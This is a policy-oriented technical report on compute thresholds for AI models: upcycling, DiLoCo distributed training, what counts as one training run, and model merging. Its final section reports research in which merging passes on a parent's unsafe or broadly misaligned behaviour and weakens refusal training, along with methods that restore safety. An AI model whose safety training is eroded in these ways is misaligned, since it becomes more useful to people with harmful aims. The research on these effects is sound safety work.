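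The upcycled model's advantage over a mixture-of-experts trained from scratch was temporary. The language model trained from scratch caught up after using about 120% of the parent's training budget. By then the upcycled model had received the same amount of new training on top of its parent's, for a total of about 220%.

A later test, in *OLMoE* (2024), was less favourable. Researchers upcycled a 1-billion-parameter model that had trained on 2 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 610 billion. This time a model trained from scratch caught up on less than the parent's training budget. They suspected that the parent's weights were so well tuned for an ordinary model that they left little room for exploration in further training. Upcycling would also have tied the researchers to some of the parent's design choices, so they trained OLMoE from scratch.

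### How the old training slows the new

Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, measured how the benefit shrinks. They trained ordinary models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, upcycled them at different points in their training, and varied how long they trained the results. For models with eight experts that use two per token, they fitted this formula:

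L = A·D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + B·N₁^(−β) + E

L is the loss, D₁ the number of tokens the parent trained on, D₂ the number of new tokens, and N₁ the parent's parameter count. The fitted constants are A = 16.3, α₁ = 0.043, α₂ = 0.085, α₃ = 0.0008, B = 8.53, β = 0.112 and E = 0.165. The logarithm is natural.

The parent's training, D₁, has two opposite effects in the formula. In the first factor, a larger D₁ lowers the loss, which gives the new model its head start. In the exponent of D₂, a larger D₁ makes each new token less useful. For a parent trained on 50 billion tokens, doubling the new training removes about 4% of the part of the loss that depends on data, compared with about 11% for a mixture-of-experts trained from scratch. Liew and colleagues think this happens because the copies start so close to a good solution that it is hard for training to make them different from one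 another, but the researchers have no theory that predicts the formula.

Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that the gain from upcycling an image model was about the same no matter how long the parent model had trained. But they measured that gain relative to continuing to train the parent, which also brings diminishing returns.

### When upcycling beats starting again

Suppose a developer has an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, and wants an eight-expert version. The formula for training one from scratch is

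L = 32.0·D^(−0.161) + 7.05·N₁^(−0.080) + 0.165

where D is the number of training tokens. The two formulas predict these losses:

| New training tokens | Upcycled | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 2.32 | 2.39 |
| 10 billion | 2.26 | 2.29 |
| 25 billion | 2.18 | 2.19 |
| 100 billion | 2.08 | 2.05 |

The researchers' formula for ordinary models gives the parent a loss of 2.29. The upcycled model is therefore still slightly worse than its parent after 5 billion tokens, because restarting at a high learning rate raises the loss at first. It overtakes the parent at about 7 billion tokens. The model trained from scratch overtakes the upcycled one soon after 25 billion, so upcycling is worthwhile only between those two points. The second point is very approximate because the two loss curves are so close together. An error of 0.015 in the predicted loss, which was typical for runs left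 out of the fit, could move it to anywhere from about 17 to 45 billion tokens.

The parent took 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP to train. The eight-expert model uses about 1.75 billion parameters per token, so 25 billion tokens of new training take another 2.6 × 10^20. At the crossing, the upcycled model has therefore taken 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP in total, while the model trained from scratch reaches the same loss with 2.6 × 10^20.

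These constants are unreliable far outside the range of the experiments, in which the billion-parameter parent was trained on at most 74 billion tokens. For a parent trained on 2 trillion tokens, like the one in the OLMoE test, they imply that upcycling would stay slightly ahead however long the new training lasted, but it didn't stay ahead in that test.

All these comparisons leave out the compute used to train the parent. A developer who doesn't yet have a parent model would do better to train the final model directly. When Liew and colleagues counted the compute for both stages, upcycling did worse than a well-planned single run at every compute budget they considered, even with the best split between the stages.

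Other ways of building on a trained model show the same slowdown. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) ran more than 450 experiments in which they trained existing models further on code or mathematics, widened them, or stacked copies of their layers to make them deeper. The same kind of formula fitted the results, and the slowdown was greater for enlarged models than for those that were only trained further. Taken literally, the formula implies that a longer-trained parent eventually produces a worse model than a shorter-trained one. Liew and Kato looked for this effect in very long runs, but the differences were too small to separate from random variation.

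### Upcycled models in production

*OLMoE* lists Qwen2, from Alibaba, and MiniCPM among the models whose developers used upcycling, though they gave few details. Nvidia's training software now includes the method as a standard feature. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a version that cuts each feed-forward layer into slices, duplicates the slices, and sets up the router so that the new model's output initially matches the parent's.

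*Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes in full two multilingual models from Alibaba, both grown from Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The larger, Marco-Mini, has 17.3 billion parameters and uses 0.86 billion per token. The team sliced the parent's feed-forward layers to make 256 small experts per block, and reset a random part of each copy so the experts would not start out identical. They then trained the model on 5.1 trillion tokens. It averaged 63.7 on English tests, against 63.3 for the ordinary Qwen3-4B.

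They report a training compute of 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP for Marco-Mini. The new training accounts for only a sixth of this:

6 × (0.86 × 10^9) × (5.1 × 10^12) = 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

The parent had 0.6 billion parameters and, like the rest of its family, appears to have been trained on 36 trillion tokens, which would have taken 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The two together match the reported total, so Alibaba seems to have counted the parent's compute, though no law required it to. The reported figure for the smaller model matches this sum less closely.

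Marco-Mini probably does not owe five-sixths of its ability to the parent. Jiang and colleagues compared upcycling with training from scratch over only 100 billion tokens, 2% of the final run, and a head start helps most early in training. A larger Qwen3 model had also translated or rewritten some of the new training data, and neither figure includes the compute used to train that model.

### Whether the new model inherits the old compute

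Marco-Mini's new training used less than 10^23 FLOP, but adding the compute used to train its starting weights puts the total above that level. The EU's guidelines include this earlier compute and use the 10^23 FLOP threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined this problem in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, under the law as of December 2024. They call starting a larger model from a smaller one's weights "model expansion", and they distinguish two situations in which the larger model could escape a threshold.

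| | Each stage below the threshold, total above | Total below, but as capable as a model above |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order (since revoked) | Unclear | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Probably covered | Not covered |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered | Not covered |

The California bill would have covered some modified models, but only if the starting model was already above the bill's threshold. The difference in the first column comes from the word "cumulative" in the EU's Act.

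To address the second column, they propose a lower threshold for expanded models. They cite studies in which expansion saved 20 to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch, so they would lower the American threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the European one from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. To allow for the largest savings, they would lower them further, to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

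A fixed discount is hard to justify because the saving depends on how long the new training lasts. In the worked example, upcycling saves about a quarter of the new compute at 10 billion tokens, but soon after 25 billion it saves nothing. Many of the cited savings also come from small models such as BERT. And if a model's total already includes the compute of a heavily trained parent, as Marco-Mini's does, lowering the threshold counts the parent's training against the developer twice.

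The discount makes more sense when the parent is tiny. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, training the small parent model took 1% of the total compute, and the grown model needed about half as much compute as ordinary training to reach the same performance. Counting the parent would barely change that total. But the saving is much like that from any better training method, and thresholds aren't adjusted for those savings either.

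They treat "model reuse" separately. It includes distillation and two related reinforcement learning techniques: kickstarting, in which trained models help teach a new one that may surpass them, and reincarnation, in which a developer uses earlier trained agents to speed up a new agent's training. They estimate that reuse can reduce the compute needed by up to ten times, and propose two remedies. One would regulate the new model whenever its teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. The other would lower the threshold tenfold for models trained this way, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

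The evidence for a factor of ten is weak. Some of it measures how much smaller the student model is rather than how much compute its training saves, and some comes from reinforcement-learning agents. In the plotted distillation results, the best students need 60% less compute than ordinary models to perform as well, a factor of 2.5. Regulating based on the teacher avoids the need to estimate a saving, but the regulator has to know that the teacher exists.

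### Counting new training only, or the starting weights too

A rule that counts only new training fails most clearly when there is very little new training to count. A developer can upcycle a model so that it initially performs exactly like its parent, and the rule would count its training compute as practically zero. The rule also restarts the count each time someone grows the model, so it sets no limit on the total compute behind a long line of descendants, even though diminishing returns would make each generation less worthwhile.

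Counting the compute used to train the starting weights errs in the other direction. In the worked example, it assigns the upcycled model about twice the compute of an equally good model trained from scratch. Overcounting is the safer error under a treaty that bans training above a cap. Liew and colleagues found no compute advantage in upcycling once they counted both stages, so a developer who had to count both would gain little by splitting a run this way. Growing a model from a very small parent may be an exception.

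The fuller count is hardest on developers who make small changes to large models. Suppose a university takes an open-weight model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^23 of its own. The total passes 10^25, although the university's share is only 2%. For fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting the new training only if it exceeds 15% of the original, and the same rule would work for upcycling. They chose this level because, by the Chinchilla scaling law, about 14% more compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation. The university would be exempt until it had added about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing the work into smaller rounds would not extend the exemption, because the 15% applies to the total added training.

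## DiLoCo: how often must copies synchronize to count as one run?

With the methods described so far, developers combine models once, or at most a few times. Some developers instead combine copies of a model hundreds or thousands of times during training, and most people would call that one training run. The arithmetic of combining them is nearly the same in both cases, so a rule that caps the compute of a "training run" needs some other way to tell them apart. Suppose eight copies each receive 2 × 10^23 FLOP under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24. Each copy is under the cap if it counts as a separate run, but if all eight count as one run, the total is 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the cap.

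### One round of DiLoCo

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. The usual approach, in which the chips synchronize after every step, is called data-parallel training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, wanted to train one model across clusters with slow connections between them, so they made synchronization much rarer. Each round has four steps:

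1. Every cluster receives a copy of the current shared model.
2. Each copy trains on its own portion of the data for H steps, with no contact between copies. An "inner" optimizer, the usual AdamW, adjusts its weights.
3. The clusters work out how far each copy's weights have moved since the start of the round, and average these changes.
4. An "outer" optimizer applies the average change to the shared model, and the next round starts from the result.

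H is the synchronization interval. With the simplest outer optimizer, the update is

θ_new = θ_old + η × (1/M) × Σ (θ_m − θ_old)

Here M is the number of copies, θ_m is the weights of copy m after its H steps, and η is the outer learning rate. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* that this is the task-arithmetic formula for merging. The shared model takes the place of the base model, and each copy's change is a task vector. If η is 1, the new shared model is the plain mean of the copies.

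DiLoCo's outer optimizer adds momentum, which carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds. Suppose a weight starts a round at 1.00 and two copies finish with it at 1.06 and 1.02. Plain averaging would set it to 1.04, but if the weight also rose in earlier rounds, momentum moves it higher. Douillard and colleagues found that averaging without momentum performed poorly.

### From every step to once at the end

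At H = 1 the copies synchronize after every step. If both optimizers are plain gradient descent, this is the same as data-parallel training. At the other extreme, H is the length of the whole run and the copies combine only once. Without momentum, that is model merging, and Douillard and colleagues themselves note that DiLoCo then reduces to a model soup. For a run of 100,000 steps, the numbers are:

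| H | Synchronizations | Where this interval occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | Ordinary data-parallel training |
| 30 | about 3,333 | Most DiLoCo experiments since 2025 |
| 500 | 200 | Main experiment of 2023 |
| 2,000 | 50 | Longest interval tested in 2023 |
| 100,000 | 1 | Model merging |

The mathematical guarantees are weaker for merging than for frequent synchronization. *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026) treats a merge as distributed training with a single round. Its proof that training converges applies to merging only if every copy stays near the shared starting point throughout its separate training. Frequent synchronization helps keep the copies close by regularly bringing them back together.

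### Longer intervals and more copies

In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model for 24,000 steps, made eight copies, and trained these for another 64,000 steps with H = 500. The copies therefore synchronized 128 times, and the whole experiment took about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP. The final model had a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of data-parallel training, which used the same compute but far more communication. A single model that used the same compute to take eight times as many steps did better still, reaching 14.72, but it took much longer to train.

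Lengthening the interval between synchronizations from 50 to 1,000 steps raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Adding copies, each with its own compute, lowered perplexity from 16.23 with one copy to 15.02 with eight and 14.91 with sixteen, but going to 64 copies brought no further improvement (14.96).

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports a better test for a compute threshold, because the total training data was held fixed and divided among the copies. The models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the copies synchronized every 30 steps. The table gives the loss for some of these models.

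| Parameters | Data-parallel | DiLoCo, 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not reported |

DiLoCo beats data-parallel training at every model size even with one copy, when there is nothing to average. Some of its success therefore comes from the outer momentum rather than from training copies separately. Still, splitting the 10-billion-parameter run between two copies gave measurably no worse results than DiLoCo with one copy.

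These small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in compute. In the fit for data-parallel training, loss is proportional to N^(−0.0953), where N is the number of parameters. Compute grows as N² because larger models are also trained on more data, so loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.048. By that measure, training with eight copies wasted nearly half the compute at 90 million parameters and about a fifth at 2.4 billion. Training with four copies at 10 billion parameters, in a run of about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, wasted around 6%.

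Charles and colleagues also fitted one formula to all the DiLoCo results:

L ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Doubling the number of copies raises the loss by about 0.8%, while doubling the model's size lowers it by about 6.6%. The formula behind these figures doesn't account for the penalty for extra copies shrinking as models grow. Separate fits for each number of copies do, but they seem slightly optimistic. The fits imply that four copies should overtake data-parallel training at around 4 billion parameters, but four copies were still a little behind at 10 billion. The two largest models used predicted rather than tuned settings, which may explain the discrepancy.

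The researchers also varied H from 1 to 300. H = 1 did worst, probably because DiLoCo then applies both AdamW and the outer momentum at every step, which isn't quite data-parallel training. Above H = 1, loss rose as the interval grew, but it rose less in larger models.

The number of copies can matter more than the synchronization interval, H. Horoi and colleagues trained a 178-million-parameter model with eight copies and got a loss of 2.950 at H = 30 and 3.008 at H = 240. With sixteen copies at H = 30, the loss was 3.005. Synchronizing an eighth as often raised the loss about as much as doubling the number of copies. With 128 copies, the loss was 3.355, which is 16.5% above data-parallel training with the same compute.

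They then replaced DiLoCo's averaging step with methods from merging research. TIES and DARE didn't help. Iso-C, which stops a few strong directions from dominating the combined change, worked much better, and with momentum added it cut the gap at 128 copies to 9.7%.

### The larger runs of 2026

Most of these models were tiny by commercial standards. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, reports larger ones. Ordinary models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, each trained with eight copies, matched data-parallel training on text and image tests. In the longest run, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, averaged 69.8 on text and 58.8 on images, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for data-parallel training. Mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion parameters in use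 per token also did about as well as their baselines. Google DeepMind (2026) has since trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four regions of the United States.

The design makes the synchronization interval hard to define. It divides the weights into 24 fragments and synchronizes each one every 24 steps, on a staggered schedule, so some part of the model synchronizes at every step. The central program that combines the fragments can proceed with only one copy, though it normally waits briefly for others. If a group of chips fails, the remaining copies continue training and the missing one catches up later.

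Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs with a public token count. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how anyone with suitable hardware could join over the internet, and how a blockchain system rewarded useful contributions. At least 70 participants contributed, with an average of about 17 in each round. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens with H = 30. That comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the draft treaty's cap.

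| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Average of seven tests | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B performs well for its compute against the two comparison models, which were trained in conventional clusters. But those models are older and used different data, and better data may have hidden some performance loss from infrequent synchronization. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled. Covenant-72B does show that a loosely connected group can train a model of this size, though it is far behind the leading models of 2026.

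### One averaging at the end

Douillard and colleagues call a single combination at the end "sub-optimal", but even the longest interval they tested allowed 32 synchronizations. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning*, tested a single final merge of sixteen small image networks that did not start from a shared pre-trained model and trained on different mixtures of photographs. When the networks never communicated during training, their average was almost useless. In another version, each network had a one-in-five chance each round of averaging its weights with one other network, or about 60 exchanges over all of training. Individually, these networks were about as poor as the isolated ones, but their average was far better.

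The occasional exchanges evidently kept the networks compatible without making each one much better. When the researchers allowed full synchronization during only a tenth of training, it helped most when that tenth came near the end.

Copies that have already shared a long period of training may not need to synchronize after they split. *Trajectory Soup* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) started from a pre-trained mixture-of-experts model with 7.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of which are used per token. It trained three branches with different data orders or settings, without any communication between them until the end, when it averaged the best checkpoints from all three. The merged model scored 68.72, against 68.55 for the best average of checkpoints from a single run with the same total number of tokens. Averaging only the final checkpoints of the branches gave 68.43.

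The differences are tiny, and each figure is for the best configuration tested. Splitting the run also sacrificed little performance because the single run had stopped improving and had little to gain from more steps. Giving all three branches the full budget of 600 billion tokens raised the score only to 68.96. Neither experiment compares one final averaging with regular synchronization in a large language model with everything else equal, so it remains uncertain how much performance is lost by skipping synchronization altogether at the scale that thresholds are meant for.

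### A fixed interval as the legal line

Legislators could set a maximum interval between synchronizations. For instance, copies that synchronize at least once every 10,000 steps might count as one run, and any others as separate runs. Developers would know before training whether their copies would count as one run, and an inspector could check the interval in the training logs without judging anyone's motives. There is also some gap in current practice where the limit could fall, since DiLoCo experiments use intervals of tens to hundreds of steps, while most merges combine finished models once. A few cases fall in between, such as Cohere's two merges and the four rounds of the 64-domain Branch-Train-Merge run.

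The experiments provide no natural cutoff for H, because loss rises gradually as H grows. The rise is gentler in larger models, so a limit based on small models would be too strict or too loose for the large ones that regulators care about. A limit on H would also ignore the number of copies, which mattered at least as much in the experiments of Horoi and colleagues.

The amount of work in a training step also varies. Covenant-72B synchronized every 30 steps and the original DiLoCo every 500, but Covenant's model was so much larger that each copy did about 5 × 10^18 FLOP between synchronizations, roughly twenty times the 2.4 × 10^17 in the 2023 DiLoCo experiment. A rule could set its limit in FLOP or hours instead of steps, but it would still have to define a synchronization. Decoupled DiLoCo exchanges a different fragment of the model at every step. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces exact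 synchronization with approximate mixing, so the copies may agree closely without ever becoming identical.

Any numerical limit would also influence how developers design their training. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* objects to a proposed American rule on cloud customers because people who want to avoid the rule can see from a numerical threshold exactly what they need to do. The objection applies to every threshold, including those on compute. It is especially serious for an interval limit because a longer interval reduces quality so little that developers might avoid the rule with almost no sacrifice, whereas staying under a compute cap means giving up some capability.

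The line between one run and repeated merges would matter most under a summed-parent rule. Suppose two copies each do one unit of training per round for ten rounds, for an actual total of 20 units. If every synchronization counted as a merge and the rule added up both copies' full histories each time, the total would be 2,046. A lineage count gives 20 whether the law treats the training as one run or ten merges, so it doesn't require drawing the line.

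### Purpose, control and combined weights

The alternative is to ask what the separate training was for, who directed it, or what happened to the weights. US financial law offers a precedent for looking at purpose. Banks must report large cash deposits, and splitting a deposit into any number of pieces to avoid the report is an offence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to developers splitting a training run to stay below reporting thresholds.

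A common-purpose test would treat copies as one run if their developers trained them to be combined. It handles the clear cases well. DiLoCo and Trajectory Soup would each count as one run, despite their very different synchronization intervals, while two strangers' models that a hobbyist later averages would not. The test would also cover FlexOlmo's data owners, who follow a joint procedure without ever synchronizing. But purpose is hard to prove, and it can change. Two laboratories might train models for their own use and decide a year later to merge them.

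Common control is easier to document, since contracts and management records show who was in charge. It suits a company that trains one model across several of its own sites. Epoch AI's *how far can decentralized training over the internet scale* also describes projects in which many small operators pool their computers, and common control works less well for those. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of project by whether a central entity coordinates the work.

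Covenant-72B falls between them. No one controlled all the hardware, and participants came and went freely. Yet the project's developers chose the architecture, the data and the synchronization interval, and changed the learning rate partway through, while a validator program selected which contributions to use in each round. If control means control of the machines, this was at least 70 separate efforts averaging less than 7 × 10^21 FLOP each, below even the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10^22. If it means control of the training recipe, this was one run of 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The second reading makes more sense, because the threshold is supposed to track the model's capability, and there was only one model. But control can't be the only test, because a company that trains two unrelated models controls both runs.

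The remaining option is to count copies as one run if anyone ever combined their weights. This rule doesn't have to set a synchronization interval or rely on evidence of intent, and inspectors could partly check it with the tests for common descent. It also treats DiLoCo and merging alike, as the arithmetic suggests a counting rule should. Some designs would still need a ruling. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026), participants regularly average their shared layers, but each expert's weights come from the participant that owns it, adjusted towards some of the other experts. Since every participant trains the shared layers, it seems right to count all of their training.

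This test can apply only after the weights have been combined. Until then, two models under a cap are both lawful, so a treaty meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing would act too late. A regulator can assess purpose and control in advance from a declared training plan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *The Closing Window* (2026) both predict that distributed training will make large runs harder to monitor. For projects that declare themselves, a regulator could use a joint plan or common direction to decide who needs approval before training, and the combined weights to decide how much compute to attribute to the finished model.

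## Merging specialist models into broader and more hazardous capability

Counting rules measure how much compute went into a merged model's parents. A merged model could also be dangerous because of the skills its parents learned. If one parent is good at a particular subject and another at coding, the merged model might be able to do a task that neither parent could, but only if it can use the two skills together. Testing each skill separately, as Cohere did with Command A's domain experts, can't show whether the merged model can combine them.

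### Japanese plus mathematics

The best-known test of combining skills through merging had a harmless goal, solving maths problems in Japanese. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024; journal version 2025), Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the company Sakana AI merged three 7-billion-parameter models, all fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. One specialised in Japanese and two in English-language mathematics.

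The researchers merged the models with DARE-TIES and used a search program to choose the settings, such as how much of each parent's task vector to keep. The program scored each merged model on 1,069 maths questions in Japanese, then tried new settings close to those that had worked best. After 1,000 trials, the researchers tested the best merge on 250 other questions. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the model had reasoned in Japanese.

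| Model | Correct, % |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (shared ancestor) | 2.0 |
| Japanese parent | 9.6 |
| Maths parent, WizardMath | 18.4 |
| Maths parent, Abel | 30.0 |
| TIES merge, standard settings | 4.4 |
| DARE-TIES merge, standard settings | 35.2 |
| Best single parent after fine-tuning on the 1,069 questions | 43.2 |
| Evolved merge | 52.0 |
| Evolved merge with extra layers from the Japanese parent | 55.2 |
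| GPT-4 | 78.8 |

The evolved merge did far better than any parent, and better than a parent fine-tuned on the same questions. However, WizardMath solves 83.2% of the English test from which the 250 questions were translated, so it already had most of the mathematical skill but couldn't use it reliably in Japanese. Akiba and colleagues examined a similar merge of two 13-billion-parameter models and found two kinds of improvement over the maths parent. Sometimes that parent had solved the problem but explained it in English, which scored nothing. In other cases it had misinterpreted the Japanese question or made reasoning errors.

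The merge therefore combined two skills, mostly by making an existing ability available in another language. Akiba and colleagues also report that the merged model solved some problems that all three parents failed. The totals alone wouldn't prove this, because the parents could have solved 58% of the test between them if each had solved different questions.

### Using two skills in one task

*Model Merging* (2026) presents this kind of result as a general property of merging. Its example is a coding model merged with a Japanese model to produce one that can code in Japanese. Studies using tasks designed to require two skills at once have had much more mixed results.

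Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, combined mathematics with programming. They used LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the base model unchanged. An adapter stores its change to a layer as two thin grids, B and A, as FlexMoRE's compressed experts do. The researchers merged two adapters by adding their changes:

ΔW = α₁B₁A₁ᵀ + α₂B₂A₂ᵀ

They trained only the two shares, α₁ and α₂, separately for each layer, using a small sample of both adapters' data. In the test, the model had to write programs to solve word problems with awkwardly large numbers, such as a pie cut into 425,558 pieces.

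The base model solved 5.9% of the problems, the code adapter 8.0%, the maths adapter 14.2% and the merged model 21.1%. Prabhakar and colleagues argue that at least 5% of the problems must have needed both skills. If each adapter still solved every problem the base model could, the two together solved at most 16.3%. Without that assumption, the maximum is 22.2%, above the merged model's score. The result still suggests that the skills worked together, since there is little reason to expect the adapters to have solved so few of the same problems.

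Training one adapter on both datasets gave 18.8%, partly because that model sometimes failed to answer in code. But in a different test, of how well models cope with changes in a question's layout, every method of merging three adapters did worse than training on the mixed data.

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness*, found that combining two adapters rarely let a model connect the facts each had been trained on. They trained one adapter on who was married to whom and another on where each spouse lived. All the relationships were invented, so the base models couldn't have learned them already. They then asked the combined models where a person's spouse lived. Across six base models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the combined models answered between 1% and 8.8% of the questions correctly, even when prompted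 to reason step by step.

Chen and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified one-layer model. One adapter changes the output when the input names a person and asks for their spouse. The other changes it when the input names the spouse and asks where the spouse lives. A question that requires both steps partly matches each pattern, so the adapters push the output towards a blend of the spouse's name and a place. Nothing makes the model look up the spouse and then use that name in a second lookup.

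Accuracy rose to between 73.5% and 95.1% when both adapters had also trained on worked examples that applied the two-step pattern to other people. When only one adapter had trained on those examples, accuracy never exceeded 35.3%. The merged model could combine test facts that still came from separate adapters, but someone had to prepare both adapters for that kind of question. As with FlexOlmo's frozen layers, most of the gain came from coordination before the merge.

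Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, tested merging on procedures rather than facts. They fine-tuned models to join letters from several words, find the next letter of the alphabet, or multiply using the number that computers assign to a letter. They then tested merged models on problems that required two of these procedures. The table compares merging with training one model on both skills. Neither model was trained on combined problems.

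| | Next letter, then multiply | Join letters, then next letter | Join letters, then multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, merged | 2.0% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on both skills | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, merged | 70.4% | 54.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on both skills | 3.6% | 60.9% | 72.1% |

The base model mattered more than whether the researchers merged models or data. Qwen2.5 could often chain two procedures it had learned separately, while the older Llama 2 rarely could. Merges of today's much stronger models may therefore combine skills better than these experiments suggest. But Chen and colleagues still had the problem with stronger base models, including Qwen2.5 and a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, so new facts may be harder to combine than procedures.

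Some abilities may need joint training. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) studied "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about the internal calculations of other models. An oracle trained on two tasks together became good at auditing models, although it was not directly trained to do this on either task. Oracles trained on one task each were weak at auditing, and no weighted merge of those two oracles matched the jointly trained one.

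Merging can also weaken skills the parent models already had. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged Qwen2.5's 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model with either its mathematics specialist or its code specialist. The merged models mostly scored between their parents, but they scored below both on hard mathematics.

### When a higher score is misleading

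A merged model's average score can rise while one of its skills gets worse. Morrison and colleagues' assembled experts scored far above the starting model on average but worse on chat (38.7 against 48.9). *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (2026) therefore counts a merge of two experts as successful only if it beats the base model on both experts' tasks. This is a better standard for hazards too, since a dangerous project might need all of its component skills. But a model could meet it without being able to use the two skills together.

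Claims that merging creates entirely new abilities need similar care. *Model Merging to Evolution* (2026) describes an evolved merge that solved 13.95% of the ARC-Challenge science questions all its original experts had failed. These are multiple-choice questions, usually with four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. On MATH, where a model has to produce the answer rather than choose it, the figure was 2.26%. Some of that may be luck, because an expert that failed a problem once might solve it on another attempt.

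Researchers also usually choose parent models that suit the test. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) warns that merging adapters from public collections is harder, partly because their documentation often doesn't make clear which ones to choose.

### Effects on safety training

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. Merging can weaken this training because, like any other fine-tuning, it works by changing the weights. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several common merging methods and found that they passed on a poorly aligned parent's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. Their remedy was to include examples of safe behaviour in the data used to choose the merging weights, so that safety counted as one of the skills to keep.

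Unsafe behaviour survives merging particularly well when both parent models have it. Zhou and Rodolà merged pairs of models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The merged models kept most of the misalignment regardless of each parent's share in the merge. When only one parent had such an unintended ability or behaviour, merging usually weakened it faster than it weakened the skill that parent's developers had deliberately trained.

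A merged model can lose safety training even when none of its parent models is dangerous. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with the base model it was tuned from. Scores on a test of toxic text got worse as the base model's share increased. Scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, barely changed, with Qwen's staying between 60% and 62%.

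The paper's measurements don't establish its conclusion that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. A base model often follows instructions poorly, so a merge that follows them well but refuses less could be more useful to someone with harmful aims than either parent. The flat WMDP scores are also unsurprising, because both parents in each merge had learned nearly the same facts.

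Other researchers use merging to restore safety training. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues) added the weight changes from alignment training to specialist models, which made them safer while preserving their usefulness. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) addresses fine-tuning that accidentally erodes safety, which can happen even when the data is harmless. It compares each layer of the fine-tuned model with a safe model and merges only the layers that have moved away from safe behaviour. Morrison and colleagues included a dedicated safety expert in their assembled model, which scored 94.0 for safety, compared with 51.3 for the starting model.

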